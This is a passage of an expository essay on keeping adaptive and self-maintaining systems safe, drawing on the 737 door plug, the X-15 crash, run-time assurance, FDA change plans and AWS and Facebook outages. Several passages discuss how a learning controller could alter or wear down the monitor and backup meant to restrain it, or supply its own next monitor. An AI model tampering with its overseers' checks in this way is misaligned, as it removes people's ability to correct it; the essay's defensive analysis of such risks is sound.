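Knight and Leveson were defending their own work, but their statistical argument was stronger than their critics'. The critics had counted identical faults, which does not measure how often different faults cause failures on the same input. Stricter rules might still have reduced these shared failures, but the critics had no controlled experiment to show it.

Interest in N-version programming has revived because its main drawback was cost, and large language models have made writing code much cheaper. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to use these models to generate many versions of a program. Versions from one model may well share faults, as the students' programs did, so somebody would have to measure how often they fail together.

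Two programs that do the same job can be useful even if nobody knows which one is right when they disagree. Knight and Leveson explain that two different programs control the slats and flaps in the Airbus A310, and the system disconnects if they disagree for long enough. The pilots can then land safely by other procedures. On the railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, the signals turn red if two programs disagree. Both systems need a safe state to fall back on, and a machine that has to keep itself running may not have one.

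### The 737 door plug

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a door plug, a panel that fills the opening for an exit door the airline does not need, blew out of its left side. Eight people had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. One participant in the 2024 exchange cited the accident as evidence that control fails where intelligent agents forget to look. The participant imagined one worker who was distracted by his phone and didn't put the bolts in, and another who skipped the inspection after a bad conversation with his girlfriend.

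*In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, traces the accident to Boeing's factory and rules out the airline's maintenance. In September 2023, Boeing workers removed the four bolts that held the plug down and opened it so that a supplier's staff could replace five faulty rivets nearby. Boeing's procedure required a removal record, which lists the steps for putting parts back and triggers an inspection, but nobody wrote one. The only member of the door team with experience of opening these plugs was on leave.

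The next day, when no one from the door team was on duty, somebody closed the plug without the bolts. Insulation then covered the empty holes. An inspector signed off the rivets, the only work on record. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing*, the plug crept upwards over 154 flights before it came free.

No software was at fault, but the accident shows how the assumption that a checked object stays fixed can fail. The fuselage arrived at the factory with the plug's four bolts in place, but the aircraft flew without them. Their removal went unrecorded, like a code change that bypasses configuration control. The accident also shows how a shared cause can defeat redundancy. Boeing's engineers calculated that one of the two lower bolts alone would have held the plug, but a single job had removed all four bolts.

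Nobody checked the bolts, but Boeing had revised the procedure for removing parts 11 times between 2013 and 2023. From 2018 to 2023, the procedure was involved in 16 breaches of the regulations, of which Boeing reported nine and the FAA identified seven. The instructions still ran to more than 50 pages and gave more exceptions than directions. The FAA accepted each of Boeing's remedies, but workers kept removing parts without records. In the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), the Board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said that the deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA".

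The accident is therefore poor evidence for the participant's deeper claim that no controller can know in advance which factors matter, because people knew about this factor and failed to correct it. It is better evidence that small failures combine, since the Board lists six barriers that failed. It also gives reason to doubt that a more intelligent controller would be safer because it would notice more, since the weak premises at Boeing were that corrections would be sound and timely.

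The participant added that the plug blew out after two earlier disasters, when control ought to have improved. The Board's account partly explains this. Boeing's response to the 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 helped create a new danger. The company cut production and lost workers, and the pandemic made the losses worse. When it expanded again in 2022, it hired people who had never worked in manufacturing, without assessing the risk.

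Correction after the accident was much faster. The FAA grounded the affected aircraft the next day. By mid-February airlines had inspected 169 of the 171, and every one had its bolts. Boeing and its supplier then designed lanyards that leave a removed bolt hanging in plain view, and catches that stop workers from fitting the cabin wall panel over an unsecured plug. In May 2025 the two companies were still working to get the new design certified.

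### Learning from accidents

The industry has repeated this sequence many times. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimate that airline accidents and attacks killed one passenger per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. That record is the best evidence for the claim, made by a commenter in the 2024 exchange, that errors need not accumulate.

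Some of the lessons came from fatal crashes. The first MAX crash, in October 2018, killed 189 people after software called MCAS, acting on one faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had not classified such a failure as catastrophic. It was still working on a fix when MCAS caused a second MAX crash in March 2019, killing 157 people. The revised software compares readings from two sensors. The lessons applied to the whole fleet because the other aircraft were nearly identical to the ones that crashed.

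If the first failure could be irreversible, people have to learn from milder events with the same causes. Aviation also learns from such events. The door plug accident killed nobody but changed how Boeing builds aircraft. How much warning people can expect depends on how common near misses are. If near misses are a hundred times as common as catastrophes from the same cause, and each event occurs independently, the chance of at least one near miss before the first catastrophe is 100/101, or 99 per cent. The chance of at least 16, the number of breaches linked to Boeing's procedure, is about 85 per cent. If near misses are only as common as catastrophes, those chances fall to 50 per cent and one in 65,536.

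Some differences from an airliner make self-learning AI easier to control, and others make it harder. Developers can copy a program and test it in thousands of simulated emergencies, which costs far less than crashing aircraft, and they can send a correction to every copy at once. But the program keeps changing, so the version now running may no longer have the faults that a near miss revealed last month, and it may have new ones. The slow harm that Petillo worries about, in which machinery gradually changes its surroundings, might give years of warning. Those years would help only if people could still read the signs and had the power to act on them, as Boeing and the FAA did for a decade.

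## Flight controllers and medical software that change after approval

Some machines have to change too quickly or too often to repeat the analysis and tests that airliner software requires after each change. Their designers give up the assumption that the machine stays the same, so they need to keep something else fixed and base the assurance argument on that. Engineers have tried this in flight control since the early 1960s, and medical regulators have recently begun to let manufacturers retrain approved software without a new approval.

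### The X-15's self-adjusting controller

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and it could climb above 350,000 feet, where the air is too thin for the tail to steer it. On the way down, the tail quickly became effective again.

A flight controller damps unwanted rotation by moving the tail in proportion to the error, which is the difference between the actual and intended rates of rotation. The ratio of tail movement to error is called the gain, and the right gain depends on the density of the air. Suppose an aircraft is rolling 10 degrees per second faster than the pilot wants, and one correction removes 80 per cent of the error, leaving 2 degrees per second. In denser air, where the tail has three times the effect, the same movement removes 240 per cent. The error becomes −14, the next correction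 makes it about +20, and the swings keep growing. A low gain avoids this but corrects little of the error in thin air.

Two of the three X-15s had gains that the pilot selected. The third had the MH-96, a controller from Minneapolis-Honeywell that adjusted its own gain. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how it worked:

1. A simple circuit, the model, converted the pilot's stick movement into the rotation the aircraft ought to show. If the pilot asked for a roll of 10 degrees per second, the model reached 6.3 after a third of a second and then levelled off towards 10.
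2. The controller compared this with the measured rotation, multiplied the difference by the gain and moved the tail.
3. A separate circuit measured how strongly the system was oscillating at the frequency where instability would first appear.
4. If the oscillation exceeded a preset level, the circuit lowered the gain. Otherwise it raised the gain.

The controller therefore kept searching for the highest gain just short of instability, and it did not need to measure airspeed. The model, the preset level and the upper and lower limits on the gain stayed fixed.

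The MH-96 flew 65 times, and NASA judged it better than the fixed-gain system for flights out of the atmosphere. It damped oscillations earlier in re-entry and coped when an experimental coating made one side of the tail an inch thicker than the other. But it compensated so well that pilots usually didn't notice when electronic parts failed, and they missed the slight change in trim that normally signals that the landing gear has moved. An adaptive system can thus mask evidence from the person who is supposed to supervise it.

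A more serious weakness was that the controller estimated its stability from a single signal, which several things could distort. Electrical noise could drive the gain too low. Play in the linkages hid the oscillation, so the gain could stay at its maximum while the air thickened. Large commands could overload the electronics and mask the oscillation, causing the gain to rise when it should have fallen. The tail surfaces could move at no more than 26 degrees per second, so at high gain they lagged behind the commands, and their late movements sustained the oscillation. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll. On two earlier flights, pitch commands used up their full range of movement, and the pilot briefly lost control of roll.

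### The accident of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was flying the third X-15 when it broke up. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of a wing-tip experiment began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Management had not required environmental tests because the experiment did not count as critical to flight. Two malfunction lights came on, the readings on the ground became erratic, and the aircraft slowly turned away from its direction of travel while ground control kept telling Adams that he looked "real good".

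At 10:34:01 Adams reported that he was in a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. The aircraft came out of the spin 29 seconds later in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the tail surfaces to their limits and back as fast as they could move. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, and Adams was killed.

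The accident board considered whether vertigo had impaired Adams. It recommended screening future X-15 pilots for vertigo and giving ground control a heading display (Popular Science, *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*). Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. They attribute the start of the accident to the arcing and the break-up to the oscillation. They also think the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted it when the signs of trouble appeared. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the crash the first and only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

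Adams could have switched off the MH-96. Barshi and colleagues conclude that this would probably have prevented the oscillation, and that he was supposed to do it when he took direct control of the small steering rockets. He apparently forgot while under an extremely high workload. This backup depended on a pilot whose instruments were showing incorrect information.

### What later control theory added

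Engineers usually use margins to describe how much error a fixed controller can tolerate. A gain margin of 2 means that the system stays stable until its corrections become twice as strong. Dydek (2007) points out in *Robustness Margins and High Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* that these standard tools don't apply to adaptive controllers. The MH-96 had almost no gain margin when it worked as intended, because it kept the gain close to the edge of instability.

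Newer methods start from a mathematical proof of stability. In 2008, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the accident in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, assuming that one tail surface suddenly lost 80 per cent of its effect. With a reconstructed MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, spun and began to oscillate, much as the real one did. It recovered and completed the flight when the simulation used a modern adaptive controller instead.

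The modern controller updates many parameters, whereas the MH-96 changed one gain per axis. Unlike the MH-96, it can also distinguish error caused by the limits of the tail's movement from error caused by a change in the aircraft, and it learns only from the second.

Dydek and colleagues claim that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. Their simulation is weak support for that, because they chose the 80 per cent loss, whereas Barshi and colleagues describe an intermittent electrical disturbance that also affected the pilot's instruments. Boeing funded the 2008 work and employed one of its three authors. The stability proof also covers only damage in which control surfaces lose some of their effect and have known limits of travel. Limits on how fast the surfaces can move, which mattered so much on the X-15, need more theory. *Adaptive Flight Control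 in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) handles them with an added filter, but the filter introduces further lag that the controller must overcome.

### Neural networks on an F-15

NASA tested a more ambitious kind of adaptation in the 2000s on a modified F-15 fighter. A conventional control law calculated how the aircraft should respond, and small neural networks added corrections to its commands in pitch, roll and yaw. The networks changed their weights during flight to reduce the gap between the desired and actual response. NASA hoped they could compensate for damage that nobody had programmed them to handle.

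Engineers limited the size of the networks' corrections and the range of speeds and altitudes in which the networks could operate. The aircraft kept its ordinary flight controller, and either the pilot or automatic monitors could return control to it. The networks could still learn badly, but these safeguards outside the networks limited how much and for how long bad learning could affect the aircraft's motion.

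In 2007, John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported on a series of flights in which the test computer simulated one side of the horizontal tail freezing in place, and pilots then tried to fly in formation with another aircraft. With the networks on, the response in pitch generally improved, but in roll the pilots tended to fall into an oscillation in which their corrections and the aircraft's response reinforced each other. Tests of the networks alone would not have been representative, because a pilot learns how an aircraft responds while the networks are changing that response.

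NASA moved on to simpler schemes. Orr and VanZwieten, who worked on adaptive control for launch vehicles, observe that many adaptive controllers look like a "black box" to a cautious systems engineer even when the mathematics is rigorous. The controller for NASA's Space Launch System rocket therefore keeps a conventional design, and the adaptive part can only raise or lower its overall gain within preset limits. In flight tests on a piloted jet, engineers set out to provoke a problem like the one that destroyed the X-15, under conditions where they could stop it. They added a filter that pushed the airframe towards a large structural oscillation, and the adaptive controller suppressed it.

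### Run-time assurance

A more general technique leaves the learning controller unverified and checks what it is about to do. Engineers call this run-time assurance. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that people could upgrade control software while it was running. It works as follows:

1. The unverified controller, which may be a neural network that is still learning, proposes an action.
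2. A verified monitor calculates the worst state the machine could reach before the next check.
3. The monitor determines whether a simple, verified backup controller could still bring the machine to safety from that state.
4. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, a switch hands control to the backup immediately.
5. The unverified controller regains control only after the machine has a comfortable margin again.

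Suppose a driverless cart is approaching a wall at 20 metres per second. Its backup brakes the cart at 4 m/s², the learner can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the monitor checks every half-second. Braking from 20 m/s takes 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres. Before the next check, however, the learner could accelerate to 21 m/s and travel 10.25 metres, and braking from 21 m/s takes 55.1 metres. The monitor must therefore let the learner continue only if the wall is at least 65.4 metres away.

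Suppose the gap is 70 metres, so the learner keeps control, and it accelerates as hard as it can. Half a second later the gap is 59.75 metres and the speed is 21 m/s. By the same calculation, the cart now needs a gap of 71.25 metres, so the backup takes over. The cart stops after 55.1 metres, 4.6 metres short of the wall. A monitor that compared the gap only with the current braking distance could act too late. At 52 metres and 20 m/s, it would leave the learner in control because the cart could still stop with two metres to spare. If the learner then accelerated until the next check, the cart would hit the wall at more than 10 m/s even with the brakes fully on from that point.

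This argument holds even if nobody knows what the learner has learned. Only the monitor, the switch and the backup have to stay fixed, and they can be small enough to certify by ordinary methods. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, give a related reason for moving some checks from the design stage into operation. A learning robot could adopt a huge number of behaviours, but a monitor only has to check the one the robot is adopting now. They also note that a robot that learned to swing up a pendulum by watching a person moved its hand quite differently from the person, so a safety assessment of the demonstration might not have applied to the robot.

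The technique needs a known safe state. For the cart this is standing still, but an aeroplane has to keep flying until it can land. The F-16 has a system that rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up shortly before a crash into the ground becomes unavoidable. The unverified controller here is the pilot, who may have lost consciousness. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot slows down when radiation passes one threshold and halts when it passes a higher one. It then ignores commands to move and waits for someone to retrieve it, so its safe state relies on people.

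The monitor also needs an accurate model of the dynamics. If the track is wet and the brakes slow the cart at only 3 m/s² instead of 4, the cart that should have stopped 4.6 metres short of the wall will hit it at about 9 m/s. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose monitoring such assumptions. When one fails, software would mark the affected claim in the assurance argument as open again, and someone would have to supply new evidence. They have built the design stage of this scheme, but the stages that operate in service are still only proposed.

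Finally, the learner must not be able to alter the backup. If it changed the braking figure in the monitor's memory from 4 to 8, the monitor would treat 38 metres as enough at 20 m/s. The learner could also weaken the backup without touching any code. If both used the same brake pads, a learner that braked hard all day would gradually wear them out. The designer has to separate the learner and the backup physically as well as in software, or have somebody inspect the pads.

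### Aviation rules on learning in service

Regulators accept bounded adaptation more readily than open-ended learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It assumes that developers train and freeze the model before approval, and it excludes learning in service. In November 2025, EASA built on this guidance with NPA 2025-07, its first formal regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation.

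The industry has been drafting a matching process standard, which SAE in the US calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE in Europe calls ED-324. The drafts limit the first edition to offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers before installing it. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA also distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI, and says the second needs continuing assessment in operation.

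Under these texts, manufacturers can still collect recordings from the fleet, retrain the model on the ground, test the new version and submit it as a change. This keeps the model fixed between updates but is slower than letting it learn in service. A controller like the MH-96, which adjusts a few gains by a fixed rule, can go through ordinary software certification, but the tests have to cover the whole range of gains it might reach.

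### Changes that medical regulators approve in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further. Normally, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to an approved medical device has to apply again. In December 2022 Congress authorised the FDA to approve certain changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024 and an updated version in August 2025. It asks for three parts:

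- A description of modifications, which lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- A modification protocol, which states how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it, and release the update.
- An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

For example, a company might sell a program that flags suspected bleeding on brain scans. Under its plan, the company might be allowed to retrain the program for a new model of scanner, and to release the update under the plan only if it meets set levels of accuracy on scans not used in training. If the update passes, the company records the result and releases it without another application. The company could not use the plan to turn the program into a detector of tumours, because changes have to stay within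 the device's intended use. In most cases the company also needs the FDA's agreement to change the plan.

Plans can cover automatic updates and updates that adapt a device to one hospital. But the FDA expects each modification to be specific enough for the manufacturer to verify and validate. A plan that said only "the model will continue to improve" would give the manufacturer nothing to test. By mid-2025 the FDA's public list contained more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but only a small minority, probably dozens, had a plan.

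The wording of the protocol's test makes a large difference. Suppose the brain-scan program finds 92 per cent of bleeds, and the company tests each update on 500 scans that show a bleed. Chance can shift the result by about 2.4 percentage points either way, so the test cannot reliably detect a loss of one point. If the protocol requires only that each update not be detectably worse than the previous version, ten updates could each lose a point and take the program from 92 to 82 per cent. A company can prevent this by comparing every update with the original version or with a fixed minimum.

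### Models that alter their own evidence

A retrained medical model can also go wrong even when everyone follows the protocol, because its earlier warnings changed the patient outcomes it is retrained on. Suppose that 40 per cent of patients with a certain pattern of test results used to die. A model learns this and warns the staff, who treat these patients earlier, and deaths fall to 20 per cent. If the company retrains the model on the new records, it learns that the pattern carries a 20 per cent risk. If the model warns staff only when the risk is above 30 per cent, it will stop flagging these patients. Without the warnings to prompt early treatment, deaths may rise again.

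Akhil Vaid and colleagues measured this effect in 2023, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*. They simulated the use of prediction models with records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions at hospital systems in New York and Boston. They held sensitivity (the share of dying patients that the model flags) fixed and measured specificity (the share of surviving patients that it leaves unflagged). A model that predicted death lost 9 to 39 per cent of its specificity after one round of retraining on data that its own use had affected. A new model for predicting death also lost 8 to 15 per cent if the hospital had already been using a model that predicted kidney injury.

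These figures come from a simulation and depend on assumptions about how often staff follow a warning and how well the treatment works. Real hospitals rarely know either in advance. But the distortion requires only a useful model and staff who act on it, so a better model can cause a larger distortion.

The usual safeguard, a test on recent patients, uses the same distorted records. If a warning leads to treatment that saves a patient, it looks like a false alarm in the data. Hospitals can record which warnings led to treatment and account for this in the analysis. They could also withhold warnings from a random group of patients and compare the outcomes, but that is hard to justify once the warnings save lives. The premise of defined error is weaker here because the model has changed the records people would use to find its faults.

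### Changes that are hard to bound in advance

Aviation and medicine both let a system change within bounds set beforehand. These bounds can limit the system's internals, such as the MH-96's gain, or its effects, such as the cart's distance from the wall. Bounds on effects suit a self-learning system better, because nobody has to predict what it will learn. The optimists in the 2024 exchange can cite such bounds as a good answer to the claim that safety requires foreseeing every state a learning machine could enter.

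Such bounds depend on knowing which measurements separate safe states from dangerous ones. For the cart, two measurements and basic physics are enough. Petillo's example, an invention that shifts a whole economy, has no agreed measurements, no formula for the last moment when someone could reverse the shift, and no tested backup to take over. A series of small changes can also stay within every stated limit and still cause harm that the limits don't cover.

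Broad purposes make advance approval difficult in a similar way. A plan for brain-scan software can name the scanners and the accuracy required because the program has one job. The makers of an AGI in Ellen's sense could list a few specific changes and forbid the rest, but that would rule out most of what makes the machinery general. They could instead approve learning in general, but then they would have no particular test to attach to it. They could also demand a proof that each change is safe before the machine makes it, which raises other difficulties.

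Self-maintenance puts the bounds at risk. The cart's monitor runs on a chip that will eventually fail, and its brake pads wear out. Today a mechanic replaces both and checks the work against a specification that the cart cannot edit. If a machine makes and fits its own parts, the system that the monitor is supposed to restrain may also supply the next monitor. Designers could assign that work to a separate fixed system, but that system's parts wear out too, so something outside the learner's control must be able to make and check their replacements.

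## Cloud services that repair themselves

Software in large data centres automatically restarts failed programs and moves work off broken machines. It is the closest thing in everyday use to a self-maintaining machine, although only the software repairs itself, and people still build, install and scrap the hardware. Large outages at Facebook in 2021 and Amazon in 2025 show how this kind of repair can fail.

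### IBM's autonomic computing

In 2001 IBM warned that computer systems were becoming too complicated for people to run. Some contained tens of millions of lines of code, and a team could spend weeks tracing one serious fault. The company proposed autonomic computing, named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort. Administrators would set goals, and the systems would configure, tune, repair and defend themselves to meet those goals.

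Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, described a design that researchers still use. A program called the autonomic manager controls a managed element, which could be a printer, a database or a whole business, by repeating four steps:

1. Monitor: collect measurements from the element and its surroundings.
2. Analyse: work out whether the element is meeting its goals and, if not, why.
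3. Plan: choose a set of changes.
4. Execute: make the changes.

All four steps use a shared store of knowledge, such as a record of which programs depend on which others. The loop largely overlaps with Ellen's five steps of control.

One of their examples is an accounting system that upgrades itself. It installs five new modules and tests them, and a total changes from $1,102.98 to $102.98. The tests find faulty output in three of the modules, so the system immediately goes back to the old version. A diagnostic program then uses the log files and the dependencies between modules to work out which one caused the trouble, and sends a report to a software developer, who fixes the problem. Because the old version's output is the standard for a correct answer, the tests catch new mistakes but can't reveal any that the old version already made.

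Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over low-level decisions gradually while continuing to set the goals. They predicted that automation would greatly reduce human errors but magnify the consequences of any error in the goals, and that such errors would be very hard to trace. They also thought it would be virtually impossible to build a test system as large and complex as the real one, and suggested instead running a new component in the live system, next to an established one that does a similar job.

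### One repair in Kubernetes

Many companies use Kubernetes, software that Google released in 2014, to run programs across a group of machines called a cluster. An engineer writes down the state the cluster should be in, and small programs called controllers keep moving the cluster towards it. The project's documentation page *Controllers* compares a controller to a thermostat.

Suppose an online shop needs three copies of its checkout program. A repair might go like this:

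1. Declared state: an engineer has written in a file that three copies should be running.
2. Observed state: one machine loses power and stops reporting. After a few minutes, the cluster's records show only two working copies.
3. Difference: a controller compares two with three and requests one more copy.
4. Restart: another program picks a machine with spare capacity, and an agent on that machine starts the checkout program there. The count is three again.

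If the machine is healthy and only the program has crashed, the agent restarts the program on the same machine. Whether the new copy runs on that machine or another, it normally comes from the same stored file as the old one, so the assumption that the controlled object is fixed still holds after the repair.

This works without anyone diagnosing the fault. The controller responds the same way whether a power supply burnt out or a technician pulled the wrong plug. But it corrects only departures from what the engineer wrote. If the checkout program charges the wrong prices, three running copies of it still satisfy the declaration. If a bug makes the program crash whenever it starts, Kubernetes will keep restarting it without fixing the bug.

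Restarts can also spread a failure. The agent can regularly test whether a program still responds and restart it after several failed tests. Suppose four copies can each handle 100 requests a second, and 360 requests arrive each second, so each copy gets 90. If one copy restarts, the other three get 120 each, respond too slowly, fail their tests and restart as well. Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* warns of such cascades and advises engineers to make sure a failed test means the program cannot recover.

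Above all, the cluster depends on people for what it does not contain. The engineer decided on three copies. If too few machines are left, a controller can ask for more, but as Kubernetes explains, something outside the cluster has to set them up. Usually that is a cloud company, whose staff buy the servers and replace broken ones. (No controller can make a server, which is a much harder problem.)

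### The Amazon outage of October 2025

At Amazon Web Services (AWS), one of those cloud companies, automation meant to keep a database reachable made it unreachable on the night of 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* is the company's own account of the failure, but it is detailed.

DynamoDB is a database that many AWS services and customers rely on. To reach it, a program looks up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the numerical addresses of machines that distribute incoming requests. The set of machines changes constantly, so AWS automated updates to the address records. A process called the Planner checks the machines' health and capacity and periodically writes a new plan listing which machines to use and how much traffic each should get. Three copies of a second process, the Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in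 separate groups of data centres, so that if one fails the others can continue.

The failure needed two Enactors and unlucky timing. Call them A and B, and number the plans 100 and 140 (the numbers are invented):

1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than the plan in force. It is, so A starts applying it to the database's addresses one by one, but unusual delays hold it up.
2. Meanwhile the Planner writes many more plans. Enactor B takes the newest, plan 140, and quickly applies it to every address.
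3. B then starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than 140.
4. At the same time, A finally reaches the database's main address and replaces plan 140 with plan 100. A made its check only once, at the start, and the result is now out of date.
5. B's clean-up deletes plan 100 because it is old. But plan 100 is now in force, so every numerical address behind the main name disappears.

The record became empty at 11:48 pm Pacific time, and programs that looked up the database got no address. The automation could not repair this because the deletion had left the system in an inconsistent state, in which none of the three Enactors could apply any later plan. People had to fix the record by hand. Engineers traced the problem to the DNS by 12:38 am. By 1:15, temporary fixes had restored some internal tools they needed for the rest of the repair, and by 2:25 they had restored all the records.

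Other services took much longer to recover:

| Service | What customers had trouble with | Period (Pacific time) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | Connecting to the database | 11:48 pm to 2:40 am | 2 h 52 min |
| EC2 | Starting new virtual servers | 11:48 pm to 1:50 pm | 14 h 2 min |
| Network Load Balancer | Some connections to applications | 5:30 am to 2:09 pm | 8 h 39 min |
| Lambda | Running small programs on demand | 11:51 pm to 2:15 pm | 14 h 24 min |
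| Redshift | Querying some data warehouses | 11:47 pm to 4:05 am on 21 October | 28 h 18 min |

EC2 rents out virtual servers. The software that manages its physical machines holds a lease on each one and renews it every few minutes, which requires the DynamoDB database. While DynamoDB was down, the leases gradually expired, and EC2 could not place new virtual servers on machines without a lease, though servers already running continued to work. When the database came back, the management software tried to renew so many leases at once that its attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. If, for example, it could process 1,000 requests a minute and each request expired after five minutes, three-quarters of a queue of 20,000 would expire before being processed.

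AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other fixes, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 am and restarted selected manager machines, which emptied their queues. The leases were restored by 5:28 am, but the system that connects new servers to the network then had a backlog.

That backlog caused the trouble with the load balancers, which share out traffic among servers. Health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, so healthy equipment failed one test and passed the next, and the automation kept removing it and putting it back. This extra work slowed the health checks further, until the system began taking whole groups of data centres out of service. At 9:36 am engineers turned off the automatic removal, and the connection errors stopped. Automation also failed in Redshift, where it tried to replace servers whose credentials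 had expired. No replacements could start, so the affected data warehouses stayed unavailable.

The effects reached well beyond Amazon. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans.

Of the six premises, independent faults and a sound corrector failed most clearly. Separate data centres protected the Enactors from a local power cut, but all three wrote to the same records and followed the same clean-up rule. This race could not have happened with only one Enactor, so the redundancy helped to cause the failure. The corrector was unsound because the clean-up deleted the plan in use and the health checks removed working equipment. The premise of a fixed object also failed on a small scale. Plan 100 had not changed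 after A checked it, but the plan A had compared it with had changed. If A had repeated the check and written the record in a single step that B could not interrupt, it would have rejected the old plan.

### Facebook's outage of October 2021

Amazon's engineers lost some of their tools for about an hour and a half, but Facebook's lost many of theirs, as well as the network connections they would have used to reach the machines. Facebook (2021) explains that the outage began during routine maintenance on the backbone, the company's private network between data centres. An engineer ran a command to measure the backbone's spare capacity, and it disconnected the entire backbone. An audit tool should have blocked the command but failed because of a bug. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, Facebook's spokesman had nothing to add.

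An automatic safeguard then made things worse. Facebook's DNS servers stop announcing themselves to the internet if they can't reach the data centres, since this usually means their own connection is faulty. When one site is cut off, this sends users to another. This time every site was cut off, so all the servers withdrew together, and nobody outside could find Facebook even though the DNS servers were still working. A rule that makes sense for one faulty part can shut down a service when many parts appear faulty at once. Amazon's load balancer checks also had this weakness, and Amazon is now adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

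The loss of DNS also disabled many of the tools engineers use to investigate outages. The emergency network, which they use to reach equipment when the main network fails, was down too. The company had to send people to the data centres, where strict security slowed them down because the hardware is designed to be hard to modify, even with physical access. The outage lasted more than five hours, according to Data Center Frontier's *Facebook*.

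The bug in the audit tool made the corrector unsound here as well. Independence failed more seriously than at Amazon, since one fault removed both the service and the means of repairing it. The evidence was also unrepresentative, because Facebook had regularly rehearsed losing a whole region but had never rehearsed losing the backbone. The rehearsals did help with the restart, when a sudden return of traffic and tens of megawatts of electrical load could have caused new crashes.

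Santosh Janardhan, the vice-president who wrote Facebook's account, thought the extra security was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. That is reasonable for a company whose staff can eventually get into its buildings. But protection against tampering would be a more doubtful benefit in a machine that people might one day need to correct against its own programming.

In both outages, people outside the failed loop could see that something was wrong and had the authority to switch the automation off. The damage was also reversible, so a correction that came hours late still worked. These cases support the optimists' claim that errors need not accumulate, but human repair helped stop them.

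### Four types of adaptation

Kubernetes and the Enactors follow rules that engineers wrote in advance. Researchers on self-adaptive software study systems that adjust their own behaviour while running, sometimes by learning, and ask how to argue that such a system is safe. Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, classify adaptations by what the safety case must show for each. Like Kephart and Chess, they separate a managed system, which does the work, from a managing system, which changes it.

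The example is a water heater. The managed system heats incoming water to a temperature that an operator chooses, and the hazard is water leaving the tank at more than 90 °C for more than two seconds. A controller sets the heating according to three gains. The managing system adjusts the gains so that when the operator raises the temperature setting, the water reaches it in under a minute.

| Type | What the heater may change | What the safety case must show |
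|---|---|---|
| 0 | The controller's gains, while a separate monitor closes a valve and cuts the power within two seconds if the water passes 90 °C | The monitor is reliable, and no adaptation can affect it |
| I | The gains, from ten settings that are safe with any water supply the heater is meant for | Each setting is safe, the manager uses no others, and the act of switching is safe |
| II | The gains, from ten settings that are each safe only for certain water supplies | The same under stated conditions; in service, also that the conditions hold and that the system can handle any breach or that a breach is very unlikely |
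| III | The weights and structure of a neural network, which the manager alters in service | The manager's tests are suitable, it rejects any network that fails them, and it responds to warning signs; each new test result joins the safety case |

The safety case can stay the same throughout the heater's life in Types 0 and I, but it has to change in Type II. Suppose a heater is installed in a northern town where the water flows fast and is close to freezing. It starts with cautious gains that suit almost any supply. After measuring the water for a long time, the manager concludes with high confidence that the supply stays below 2 °C, and it switches to much stronger gains that are safe only for such water. It records this condition in the safety case, with the measurements that support it. If the supply later warms up, the safety case no longer holds, and the heater needs a safe way to respond.

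In Type III, there are too many possible networks for engineers to check beforehand, so the manager runs each candidate through a set of simulated emergencies and installs it if it passes. It then monitors signs of trouble, such as how long the water stays within 5 per cent of the temperature limit (above 85.5 °C). If that time exceeds, say, 60 seconds in an hour, the manager resets the controller.

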